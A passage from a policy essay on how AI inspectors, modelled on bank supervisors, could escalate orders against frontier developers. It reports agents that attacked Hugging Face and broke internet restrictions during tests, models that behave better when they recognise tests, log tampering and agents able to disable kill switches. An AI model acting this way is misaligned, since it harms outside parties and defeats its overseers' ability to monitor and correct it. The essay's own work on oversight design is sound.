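Inspectors can also ask for too much. The public will blame an inspector who misses the cause of an accident, but will rarely hear of useful research that an inspector delayed. Recruits from AI safety organisations may already believe that the danger is extreme and read ambiguous evidence accordingly. Under the "schooling" explanation of the revolving door, inspectors also have a financial motive, because complicated requirements make the people who understand them more valuable to companies.

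Supervisors' strictness seems to vary with events. Berger, Kyle and Scalise (2001), in *Did U.S. Bank Supervisors Get Tougher During the Credit Crunch?*, found some evidence that American bank examiners became stricter in the troubled years from 1989 to 1992 and more lenient in the boom that followed. The effects were small, changing bank lending by 1% of assets or less. They could be larger in AI, because inspectors have no agreed measure of risk to keep their judgements consistent and a single delay could affect a developer's main product.

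Excessive demands from inspectors could make a developer less safe. The company's own safety researchers are often the people best able to answer an inspector's questions, and preparing documents takes them away from their research. Engineers may also stop writing down half-formed worries if they expect each one to cause trouble.

Several remedies for capture would also expose this problem. A cross-firm review would show whether one team demanded far more than the others for the same risk, and the agency could record how many hours of the developer's staff time each team took up. Developers should be able to complain to someone outside the team, as banks can to the OCC's ombudsman. But a complaint should not by itself get an inspector moved, or companies would use complaints to remove the inspectors who found the most problems. The agency could fix the date of each rotation in advance and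 depart from it only if an independent reviewer found misconduct.

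## What inspectors could order, from written findings to halting training

An inspector who finds a serious weakness at an AI developer needs a way to get it fixed. Bank supervisors use increasingly severe measures, from a remark in a meeting to closing the bank. An AI inspectorate could adapt this approach, but bank supervisors have not always escalated quickly enough.

### How bank supervisors escalate

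| Measure | Who decides | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Informal comment | An examiner | Minutes |
| Matter requiring attention | Examiners, after their managers have reviewed it | Weeks or months |
| Rating downgrade | Senior agency staff | Usually until the end of an examination |
| Private agreement | Agency managers and the bank's board | Months |
| Public order | The head of the agency or a senior deputy | Months if the bank consents, often more than a year if it does not |
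| Removal of a manager | The head of the agency, after a hearing | Often years |
| Closure | The authority that chartered the bank | Hours in an emergency |

The first four measures are confidential. A downgrade can still raise what a bank pays for deposit insurance and may leave it unable to buy other banks. In a private agreement, usually called a memorandum of understanding, the bank's board promises to fix a list of problems. The agency cannot enforce the promise in court, but a bank that breaks it can expect a public order.

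A public order is legally binding, and a bank that disobeys it faces fines. If the bank contests the order, an administrative law judge holds a hearing, the head of the agency makes the final decision, and the bank can appeal to a federal appeals court. In an emergency, the agency can issue a temporary order that takes effect immediately, and the bank has 10 days to ask a court to suspend it.

Removing a manager takes longer because the agency must prove serious personal misconduct. Carrie Tolstedt, who had run Wells Fargo's branches, accepted a ban from banking in March 2023, more than three years after the OCC charged her. Supervisors can close a bank much faster. Once its capital has nearly gone, they generally have 90 days to close it or justify doing something else, and they can close a bank that is running out of cash the same day.

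### Silicon Valley Bank's unresolved findings

Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open findings from its supervisors when it failed on 10 March 2023, about three times the average for similar banks, according to a review the Federal Reserve published that April.

Supervisors had identified many of the bank's problems. In late 2021, they issued six findings about how it managed its liquidity, its ability to pay customers who wanted their money back. In May 2022, they issued three more, on the board's oversight, risk management and internal audit. That summer, they lowered the bank's management rating, which restricted its growth. In November, they issued a finding on how it managed the risk from rising interest rates.

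They also began drafting a memorandum of understanding, but had not finished it after about seven months. On 8 March 2023, the bank announced a loss of $1.8 billion on bonds it had sold. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and California's bank regulator closed the bank the day after that.

The review mainly blamed the bank's managers and board. It also concluded that supervisors had not understood how vulnerable the bank was and had done too little to make it fix the problems they did find. Staff told the reviewers they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof before reaching a conclusion. Michael Barr, who led the review, was judging policies adopted under his predecessor, so this part deserves some caution, but the unfinished memorandum does not depend on anyone's interpretation.

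The supervisors had the legal power to do more, but nothing required them to escalate as findings accumulated. An AI inspectorate could avoid this with a rule that if a serious finding is still open after its deadline, the head of the agency has two weeks to take the next enforcement step or explain in writing to the inspector general why not.

### Stricter standards for bank findings

Bank regulators have since made findings harder to issue. The OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) proposed a new standard in October 2025 and adopted it on 27 August 2026, in a rule called *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention*. It took effect on 2 November.

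Federal law lets the agencies take enforcement action over an "unsafe or unsound practice" but has never defined the phrase. The agencies' new definition covers conduct that departs from generally accepted standards of prudent operation and, if continued, would be likely to materially harm the bank's finances or create a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund. It also covers conduct that has already caused harm, according to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026).

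Examiners must also meet a stricter standard before issuing a matter requiring attention, and must prioritize material financial risks over weaknesses in policies and processes, as Cooley's *FDIC, OCC Redefine ‘Unsafe or Unsound Practices’ and Raise Bar for MRAs* (2026) explains. They can raise some lesser concerns as "supervisory observations", a new category described in Morgan Lewis' *OCC, FDIC Finalize New Bank Supervision Standards* (2026). The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but has adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026).

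American Action Forum's *Bank Supervision* describes the rule as a way to limit overreach by examiners and treat banks more consistently. It points out that findings influence banks even though they are not legally binding. The argument has some merit. A bank's board may take each finding more seriously if supervisors issue fewer of them, and the OCC has now published its manual on findings for the first time, as Jones Day's *Final OCC/FDIC Rule Provides Greater Transparency and Consistency* (2026) notes.

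But a higher threshold for findings does not by itself speed up the response to them, and the slow response was the problem at Silicon Valley Bank. It could also delay the first warning. The bank's exposure to interest rates would surely count as a material financial risk, but its weak tests of how it would cope with withdrawals might look like a fault in its processes and so fall below the threshold.

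The same standard would work badly for AI inspectors. Many of their most useful findings would concern processes, such as an alert that nobody reads, and the harm would mostly fall on people outside the company.

### An escalation ladder for AI developers

No law sets out a full ladder for AI inspectors. The table shows one that a legislature could adopt, with the cheapest measures first.

| Measure | Trigger | Evidence needed | Who decides | Appeal | Cost of a mistake |
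|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written finding | A safeguard does not work as the developer claims | One documented example | The inspector | To an ombudsman | Some staff time |
| Deadline | The weakness is serious, or managers have ignored a finding | The example and a plausible account of the harm | The head of the inspection team | To an ombudsman, within 10 days | Engineers leave other work |
| Restriction on internal use | An agent exceeds its permissions or runs unmonitored | Logs of what happened, or a test showing that it could | A senior official on call, then a panel | Hearing within a week | Slower research, including safety research |
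| Delayed release | The developer has skipped or failed an important test | Results that the agency's specialists have checked | The head of the agency | Fast-track court review | Lost sales, and customers wait for a useful model |
| Paused training run | The model behaves dangerously and the developer cannot explain or contain it | An incident, or results from several checkpoints | The head of the agency | Hearing during the pause, then a court | Idle chips and lost ground to rivals |
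| Loss of licence | The developer repeatedly defies or deceives the agency | The full record of earlier orders | A board, after a public hearing | Full court review before it takes effect | Possibly the end of the company |

The evidence an inspector needs should depend on how much harm a mistake would do and whether it could be undone. One example is enough for a finding, since a wrong one wastes a few days, but revoking a licence requires more evidence because the effects of a wrong decision could be irreversible.

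A restriction on internal use can be fairly narrow. The agency could cut off one agent's internet access, or require a person to approve that agent's changes to the company's code, without restricting any other agent.

Congress already has a template for delaying releases in the American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to covered models before releasing them. The agency would have 30 days for its review, which could be extended by another 30, and developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before release. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

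The deadline protects developers from officials who never decide, but an understaffed agency could let a dangerous model through by missing it. It would be safer to let the agency ask a judge for more time if it could show what it still had to test.

Inspectors could order a pause in training without destroying the work already done, because the developer can save a checkpoint and continue from it later. If a run used 100,000 chips that cost $2 an hour each, leaving them idle would cost $4.8 million a day, or $48 million over 10 days. If the pause were certain to prevent an accident costing $1 billion, it would be worth ordering when the chance of that accident was above about 5%. That threshold would be higher after counting the advantage that rivals would gain, and lower if the developer could use the chips for other work.

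Officials might never dare to revoke a developer's licence when there are only five or so frontier developers. The threat is most believable against a company that has deceived its inspectors. The agency would also need a plan for protecting the model weights, which would still be valuable to thieves after the developer lost its permission to train.

### Wills's powers and the European Commission's

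The supervisors Wills describes in *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* could use nearly all of these measures, with wide discretion over which to choose. He accepts that supervisors can wield real power with limited accountability, but thinks they often use it effectively. A published ladder of measures, showing developers which facts could lead to which orders, would limit this discretion. Supervisors would still need room to skip steps. If a developer's AI agent is attacking another company, for example, they should not have to issue a written finding before taking stronger action.

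Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose AI models, a category that includes frontier models. It can demand documents and evaluate a model, including by examining its source code. It can then ask the developer to comply with the Act or reduce a serious risk. If necessary, it can restrict the model's availability in the EU or have it withdrawn. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, though the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine.

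These powers can help delay or reverse a release in Europe. They are much weaker against a training run in California, because the Act mainly regulates models that developers put on the EU market and largely exempts research and testing before that. The Commission also has no staff stationed at the developers, so it depends on complaints, its own evaluations and the developers' reports to know when to act.

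### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would let the US secretary of commerce suspend or restrict a model's training, internal use or release after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". The House text defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of several things, such as help with a weapon, carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evade its developer's control.

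The secretary could start with a provisional order, which would require only a preliminary decision that the risk exists. The developer would normally get a warning and a chance to fix the problem first, but the secretary could skip this if the danger was too imminent. The order would last at most 45 days.

A developer would have 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary would have 30 days to hold it and decide. The government would have to show the company its evidence and prove the order was justified. If both used all their time, the decision would come on day 40, leaving five days to issue a final order before the provisional one expired.

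A final order would need a written finding and would last 90 days. The secretary could renew it only after making a new finding based on the facts at that time. The developer could challenge it in the federal district court in Washington, but the order would stay in force unless the court suspended it. Disobeying an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully disobeyed one could go to prison for up to 10 years. To prevent evasion, an order would normally also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained substantially on its outputs.

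The most severe power, halting training, is carefully designed. Its main weakness is that courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds until a final order replaced it. A developer could therefore lose up to 45 days of training on a political appointee's preliminary judgement. The secretary would at least have to send the order and its basis to Congress within three days.

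The bill offers less below that level. After a licensed verifier reports a weakness, a very large developer has 14 days to say what it will do about it. The verifier then has seven days to judge whether that is enough, and the government must have the results within 30 days of the report. The bill fines developers that fail to respond, but it sets no specific penalty for one that responds on time and refuses to make the change. The Commerce Department might add one in its regulations, and the attorney general could sue a developer that broke its own safety framework.

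The bill also does not create a licence to train. Large developers would have to register and pay a fee, but the penalty for not registering is only $10,000 a day, and the bill states no grounds for cancelling a registration.

Fathom (2026), which supports the bill, wants the government to have "a fuller range of tools to act upstream", before a catastrophe is imminent. The online commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* concludes that officials would see a lot but could act only on large events. Both criticisms are fair. According to a Politico story that Lau and colleagues cite, Trahan has been rewriting the bill to expand incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help build new models. Neither change would give officials intermediate powers to intervene.

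The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. Defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day, twice the FRONTIER Act's maximum. The incident must happen outside "structured testing", and the bill covers only systems the operator offers to other people, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

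### Whether inspectors should hold the stop power themselves

All these laws and bills leave the decision to stop with senior officials. An inspector at the developer could only call them.

Under the Mine Act of 1977, an American mine inspector who finds an imminent danger must order people out of the affected area, and the mine's operator can challenge the order only afterwards. Workplace safety inspectors cannot order people out. They warn the employer and workers, then recommend that the Labor Department ask a court to intervene.

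The best reason to give AI inspectors the miners' version of the stop power is speed. AI agents can do a great deal of damage in an hour, and the right official may be asleep. Even for an imminent catastrophic risk, the FRONTIER Act gives verifiers up to 72 hours after they decide the risk exists to refer it to the secretary, though they must do so as soon as practicable. An inspector with a stop power would also not need to persuade managers first, which the experience at Silicon Valley Bank suggests can take months.

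A mine inspector can usually see a cracked roof and know what it means, but an AI inspector might not be able to tell whether a strange log shows an attack or a badly designed test. The resident inspectors at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant had this difficulty even with a well-understood technology. The power to halt training would also make each inspector a target for rival developers, who could profit from a delay just before a competitor's launch. Inspectors might respond by never using the power. Staff might also say less to someone who could stop their project the same day.

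Leicht prefers to give evaluators a direct line to officials. He includes a "red button" in their remit, but only an official could order a stop, which keeps a public power out of private hands. The line's value depends on which official takes the call and whether that person understands what the evaluators are saying.

The two sides disagree partly because they have different orders in mind. Stopping a test or cutting an agent's internet connection for a few hours does little harm, while waiting could do a lot. Inspectors should be able to order these steps themselves for up to 24 hours, after which the order would lapse unless a specialist at the agency extended it. The developer's staff would carry out the order, so inspectors would not need permission to change the developer's systems.

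Pausing a training run or delaying a release costs more than cutting off the agents' outside access, and is rarely as urgent once that access is cut. For these decisions, inspectors need only a direct line to the government, provided that a qualified official is always on call, must answer within a few hours, and must record the reason for any refusal.

### What an inspector could have done in July 2026

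The attack on Hugging Face is a useful test of the ladder because the main dates are public. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident and Fortune's August coverage, OpenAI's agents attacked from 11 to 13 July, Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

An inspector would have had the best chance to intervene before the attack. OpenAI was running an evaluation that it said "prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation", and one of the models was unreleased. The monitors that read the models' reasoning were not running on these tests. An inspector could have learned all of this by reading the test plan and asking about monitoring, without predicting what the agents would do. These facts would have justified a written finding and a short restriction barring OpenAI from starting the test until the monitors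 were on. If the inspector's concern had proved unfounded, the test would have started a few days late.

This assumes the inspector picked the right test from many. A team of 15 to 20 people could not read every plan closely, but tests that encourage an unreleased model to hack would be an obvious place to start.

The attack began on a Saturday and ended on a Monday. With no monitor reading the agents' reasoning, an inspector would probably have known no more than OpenAI's staff did. The agents' message board held plenty of evidence, but only someone who knew the board existed could have found it. If a network alarm had reached the inspector that weekend, the power to stop a test for 24 hours would have been valuable. A direct line might also have worked, but only if someone had answered it on Saturday. A report 72 hours after the attack began would have arrived on Tuesday, after the attack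 had ended.

Hugging Face's disclosure on Thursday 16 July gave inspectors something specific to investigate. An agency with staff at every frontier developer could have asked all of them that day whether any of their agents had been running hacking tests between 11 and 13 July, and whether those agents could have reached Hugging Face. It could also have ordered the developers to preserve their logs and answer within 24 hours. OpenAI could then have made its discovery two or three days earlier. The order would have required very little work from the other developers, and the agency could have issued it without suspecting any of them.

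By Monday 20 July, an inspector at OpenAI would have had enough evidence to justify a broad restriction on internal use. The agency could have suspended similar tests, limited what the models involved could access, and required OpenAI to keep every transcript. OpenAI moved to contain the agents that day without an order, so the agency would have checked the containment and decided whether it covered enough of the company's other work.

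A pause in training would have been harder to justify on 20 July, because nobody yet knew whether training had caused the behaviour. The later outside investigation did not cover that question. It would have been reasonable to pause for a week or two to find out whether the next run used the same training environments, but a longer pause would have needed evidence about the cause.

*Congress moves at tech pace* reads "loss of control" in the FRONTIER Act, a bill now in Congress, as covering any model that breaks out of a test environment. On that reading, the Act would have required OpenAI to report the incident within 72 hours, by 23 July. OpenAI disclosed it publicly on 21 July, two days before the sponsors introduced the bill. An emergency order would have been much less certain. The agents had carried out a cyberattack without meaningful oversight, but the secretary would also have had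 to find a present or impending risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam responded by seeking new language on containment.

The AI Kill Switch Act, which Lieu and Moran introduced on the same day as the FRONTIER Act, would probably not have applied. The attack began inside a structured test, with a model that OpenAI had not released. The European Commission's enforcement powers did not start until 2 August.

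### The developers' own pauses

OpenAI paused work later and in stages. On 7 August, 18 days after the discovery, it said it had paused internal GPT-6 Astra work that did not meet its strengthened controls, Reuters reported. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*.

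Anthropic, whose models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, also stopped some work. In its 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

These pauses are good evidence that a frontier developer can survive a short interruption. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, six days after its largest run resumed. But the companies chose the timing and scope of their pauses. An order at a worse moment could harm a developer much more, especially if rivals kept training.

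The companies also decided for themselves when it was safe to continue. OpenAI restarted its largest run two days after METR and Redwood Research published their investigation, which had not covered OpenAI's planned repairs. An inspectorate could have set conditions for restarting in advance, such as requiring OpenAI to show that monitors covered every test and that an outside team had tried to get past the new restrictions. The inspectorate would have had to lift its order once OpenAI met those conditions, as the FRONTIER Act requires for emergency orders.

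On 20 September, an agent in another OpenAI training run got round restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and use involving tools for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. Later that month, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

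The September incident showed that OpenAI's safeguards still had gaps. It does not prove that OpenAI restarted too early in August, because it may have had a different cause from the July incident. OpenAI promised to resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards, which left the company to judge its own repairs for the second time in two months.

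## Where the comparison with bank supervision fails

Hughes thinks Amodei was right to cite bank supervision as a precedent for putting outsiders inside AI developers, since both industries change quickly and affect the whole economy. But bank examiners have advantages that AI inspectors would lack. Examiners have agreed measures of risk, strong powers over the bank and usually months to act. The loans they examine do not behave differently during an examination, and if the bank fails anyway, officials know how to close it.

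### Measuring danger

A bank examiner can start from a few numbers that all large banks calculate in much the same way. The main capital ratio divides the bank's own money, chiefly what shareholders have paid in and the profits it has kept, by its assets, weighted by risk. A safe government bond may count for nothing and an ordinary business loan in full. The liquidity coverage ratio compares the assets a bank could quickly turn into cash with the cash it would expect to lose in a stressful month.

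Capital ratios can mislead. Silicon Valley Bank's parent company reported a capital ratio of about 12% at the end of 2022, well above its minimum, because it did not have to count most of the fall in the value of its bonds. Still, examiners could identify what the ratio left out and correct for it.

AI developers have plenty of test scores but no agreed way to turn them into a measure of a model's safety. Part of the difficulty is statistical. Suppose an agent completes 300 test runs without misbehaving. If the runs are independent and typical of its real work, the developer can be 95% confident that it misbehaves less than about 1% of the time. At a million tasks a day, that could still mean almost 10,000 incidents. More runs without misbehavior would lower that limit, but nobody could be sure that the tests resembled real work.

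Amodei's idea of a speed limit on AI improvement has a similar problem. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* points out that satellites could count missiles for arms control treaties, but nobody can measure how fast AI improves itself.

Supporters of supervision argue that inspectors need discretion because there is no measure, and a rule needs a number to enforce. But without a standard, outsiders cannot easily check how an inspector used that discretion. If one inspector allows a project that another would have stopped, a court has no ratio for comparing the two decisions. The lack of a measure is a good reason to prefer inspectors to detailed rules, but also a reason to be careful about what inspectors can order on their own judgement.

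Bank examiners now face a smaller version of this problem, because banks use AI too. On 4 November 2026 the OCC gave its examiners a framework for assessing AI systems. It has four illustrative risk tiers but no mandatory scoring formula, according to The National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems*. Examiners consider what would happen if a system failed, whether anyone could reverse its actions and how much it can do without a person. A simple program that can start payments may therefore pose more risk than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. AI inspectors could grade a developer's internal agents by the same criteria without first measuring how safe the underlying model is.

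An AI inspectorate could also make its discretion easier to check. Developers could commit to claims that evidence can disprove, for example that a person reviews 95% of serious alarms within an hour. For broader judgements, inspectors could record their estimate of the probability of a serious incident in the next six months, and an inspector general could later compare these forecasts with what happened. Catastrophes are too rare to test the forecasts against, but smaller incidents would show how good the inspectors' judgement was.

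### What a developer depends on

A bank cannot take deposits without a charter. Deposit insurance, which covers up to $250,000 per customer at each bank, discourages customers from withdrawing their money at the first bad news, and the Federal Reserve can lend to a bank that runs short of cash. A bank depends on all three, so it has good reason to act on an examiner's finding even when it is not legally binding. Public backing also helps to justify intrusive examinations, because the insurance fund pays if the bank fails.

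Unlike a bank, a frontier AI developer needs no charter, has no insured deposits and does not borrow from the central bank. The case for inspecting it has to rest on the harm it could do to other people. The July attack, for example, hit outsiders and not OpenAI's customers. As The New Indian Express argues, customers' choices do not reflect that kind of harm.

Unless something replaces the charter, inspectors who find a weakness would have little to threaten the developer with. Access to computing power is one candidate. According to an article in Lawfare, leading developers are rushing to acquire more because more computation tends to produce more advanced models. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposed that companies renting out computing power identify their largest customers, much as banks must. A law could go further and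 forbid these providers from supplying a developer that refused inspection. This would work best against developers that rent their computers. Google owns data centres and designs its own chips, so officials would have to regulate it directly.

Export controls have already proved powerful. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered it to suspend all foreign nationals' access to that model and to Mythos 5, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide*. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for everyone. The controls lasted 18 days, according to okhodjaev's *The Access List*.

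Few bank supervisors could stop a company's main new product so quickly. But Anthropic said it never received detailed written support for the government's position, which concerned a way around the model's cybersecurity safeguards. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the directive as the first known American use of export controls of its kind. Export controls govern what foreigners can obtain, so they are also a clumsy way to make a developer fix the problems an inspector would ordinarily find, such as a faulty internal monitoring system.

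Government contracts give officials less leverage over AI developers than supervisors have over banks, because a developer with enough private customers can do without the government's business. The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in March 2026, yet the company released its most powerful public model three months later.

LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* examines how far current powers could cover AI hardware, training and release, and concludes that comprehensive oversight would probably need substantial new legislation. The strongest substitute for a charter would combine Wills's ban on unsupervised frontier training with a requirement that chip sellers and cloud companies check for a permit before supplying large amounts of computing power. A developer would then find it hard to train a frontier model without the agency's permission.

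The agency would also need a threat milder than cancelling the permit. The Federal Reserve used one in 2018, after the fake accounts scandal, when it barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017. The bank stayed open under the limit, which lasted more than seven years. An AI inspectorate could similarly cap the computation a developer may use for its next training run until it repairs a serious weakness. Existing customers would keep their service, and managers would have a strong reason to finish the repair.

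### Agents that act faster than people can watch

Banks often fail quickly after a slow decline. Supervisors of Silicon Valley Bank issued their first findings on its liquidity more than a year before the run that closed it within two days. Juneja and Sane (2026), in *Supervising what you cannot inspect*, warn that if AI agents manage customers' cash, many of them could react to the same signal and drain a bank even faster.

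An entire emergency at an AI developer can happen within a weekend. The July attack lasted that long, and the agents behind it left 1.2 million entries on their message board. At ten seconds per entry, one person would need about 3,300 hours to read them all, or more than 80 working weeks. A team of 20 would need about a month.

Requiring a person to approve each step would not solve the problem. Juneja and Sane doubt that someone who approves a thousand AI recommendations a day is overseeing anything. In an eight-hour day, that person would have less than 30 seconds for each recommendation.

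This weakens the case for using inspectors to catch an attack in progress, but it matters much less for overseeing the slower decisions that make an attack possible. A training run takes weeks or months, and managers usually need at least a few days to plan a test or widen an agent's permissions. A resident inspector can follow these decisions as they are made, while a yearly auditor would see most of them too late.

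During the attack, software would have to react first. Juneja and Sane recommend that banks use automatic circuit breakers, limit what AI systems can do alone, try updates on a small number of cases and keep a tested way to return to the previous version. The OCC's framework also covers "kill switches" for agents that act incorrectly, according to Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026).

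A developer could have software cut an agent's connection as soon as it contacts an address outside an approved list. Inspectors would check whether this cutoff covered every system, how quickly it worked and who could disable it. Engineers may want to disable a cutoff that keeps interrupting harmless work, and an agent with broad permissions might be able to disable it too. Even a good cutoff would miss an attack through an approved address, so people would still need to read the logs afterwards.

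### Models that recognise a test

Examining a loan does not change the borrower's ability to repay it, so a bank examiner who gets past the bank's presentation can learn how good the loan is. Bankers do react to scrutiny, and they can make that presentation misleading. In 2008 the investment bank Lehman Brothers used short-term deals to move about $50 billion off its balance sheet just before the end of a quarter, which made it look less indebted.

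An AI model may itself behave differently during an examination. Recent frontier models often recognise tests, and some behave better when they do, so a good result does not prove that a model is safe. Realistic tests also become harder to build as models get better at spotting small signs that a situation is artificial.

This evaluation awareness limits any public or private inspector who relies on tests. It is also one of the better arguments for putting an inspector inside the company, where they can see how agents behave during ordinary work. The inspector could compare logs of agents fixing the developer's real code with logs of the same model doing similar tasks in a test.

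Inspectors could also adapt a method that Juneja and Sane suggest for detecting unfair lending, in which a tester submits two applications that differ only in hints about the applicant's race or gender. An inspector could give a model the same task with and without signs that it is a test. If the model tampered with a log in 2 of 200 runs with those signs and in 14 of 200 without them, the developer's usual tests would probably understate the danger. Equal rates would be less informative, because the model might have recognised both versions as tests.

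Logs of real work also may not show whether a model would do something catastrophic, because ordinary tasks rarely give it the chance, and nobody could safely create a real opportunity to test it. If inspectors published their tests in detail, later models might learn them from training data, so the inspectorate would need to keep some tests secret and regularly replace those it had published.

When inspectors cannot tell from tests and logs whether a model is trustworthy, they should check whether the company's safeguards would work even if it is not. For example, an agent can't steal model weights it has no access to, so inspectors would have to test the access restriction but would not need to know the model's intentions.

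### No procedure for a failed developer

When an American bank fails, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) takes it over. It usually sells the bank to a healthier one or winds it up, and it pays insured depositors. Silicon Valley Bank closed on a Friday, and its customers could withdraw their money the following Monday. First Citizens Bank bought most of the business about two weeks later. At the time, the FDIC estimated that the failure would cost its insurance fund about $20 billion. The largest banks must also prepare plans, known as living wills, for their own closure.

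Bank supervision can tolerate some bank failures, though they are expensive, because officials know who takes charge and money can make up for much of the loss.

No comparable procedure exists for a frontier AI developer. A bankruptcy court could sell the developer's assets, but the court's main concern would be repaying creditors, and the model weights might be among the most valuable things to sell. No agency is responsible for taking custody of a dangerous model or keeping security staff on until the model has a safe owner.

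Some damage would also be impossible to repair. A developer can withdraw a model that runs only on computers it controls, as Anthropic did in June. *Fable's Return and Fallout* (2026) reports that the company restored customers' access on 1 July. But if a thief has copied the weights, or the developer has published them, withdrawing the model doesn't disable the copies. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) lists the difficulty of stopping a model's capabilities from spreading among the reasons frontier AI is hard to regulate.

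This strengthens the case for inspecting early, but it also means a patient, bank-style approach would sometimes be wrong. Juneja and Sane argue that regulators can judge a company by its results only if someone can reverse the harm or compensate for it. Otherwise, regulators should require particular controls beforehand. An inspector could reasonably let a small internal trial continue while asking questions about it, but would need answers before the company published the weights or moved them to a new contractor's computers.

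Congress could also require each developer to write the equivalent of a bank's living will. The plan would list every copy of the weights and everyone with access to them, and describe how to shut down each running copy. It would set aside money to guard the weights if the company failed, name a temporary custodian, and require official approval of any buyer. Customers such as hospitals would need a way to switch to another supplier.

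Inspectors could rehearse part of the plan by asking the developer to find and disable every copy of an old model. The exercise would be worthwhile if, for example, the search took three days and found an unlisted copy. No plan could recover a stolen copy, though, so inspectors should spend much of their time on preventing theft.

### What still transfers

Continuous access is as useful at an AI developer as at a bank. Bank examiners spend much of their time checking whether managers notice and control risks, and AI inspectors could do the same because this work does not require a capital ratio. According to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), the OCC recognises that validating a bank's AI system once may not be enough if updates or new instructions change how it behaves. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment of AI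 developers for much the same reason.

Long experience of one company would also be useful at AI developers, as it is at banks. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue for regulating the developer as a whole. An inspector who had worked there for two years would know which team tends to postpone its tests and which manager to call on a Saturday. Hughes suggests rotating senior inspectors after three years instead of the five the OCC allows.

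An inspector who knows one company well can still miss a weakness that several companies share. Barr describes how the Federal Reserve looks for risks that could hit many banks at once. Juneja and Sane describe a ransomware attack on one technology supplier that cut about 300 Indian banks off from the payments network. AI developers could have a similar weakness if they bought training environments or security software from the same firm. This risk is another reason to back up resident inspectors with a central team.
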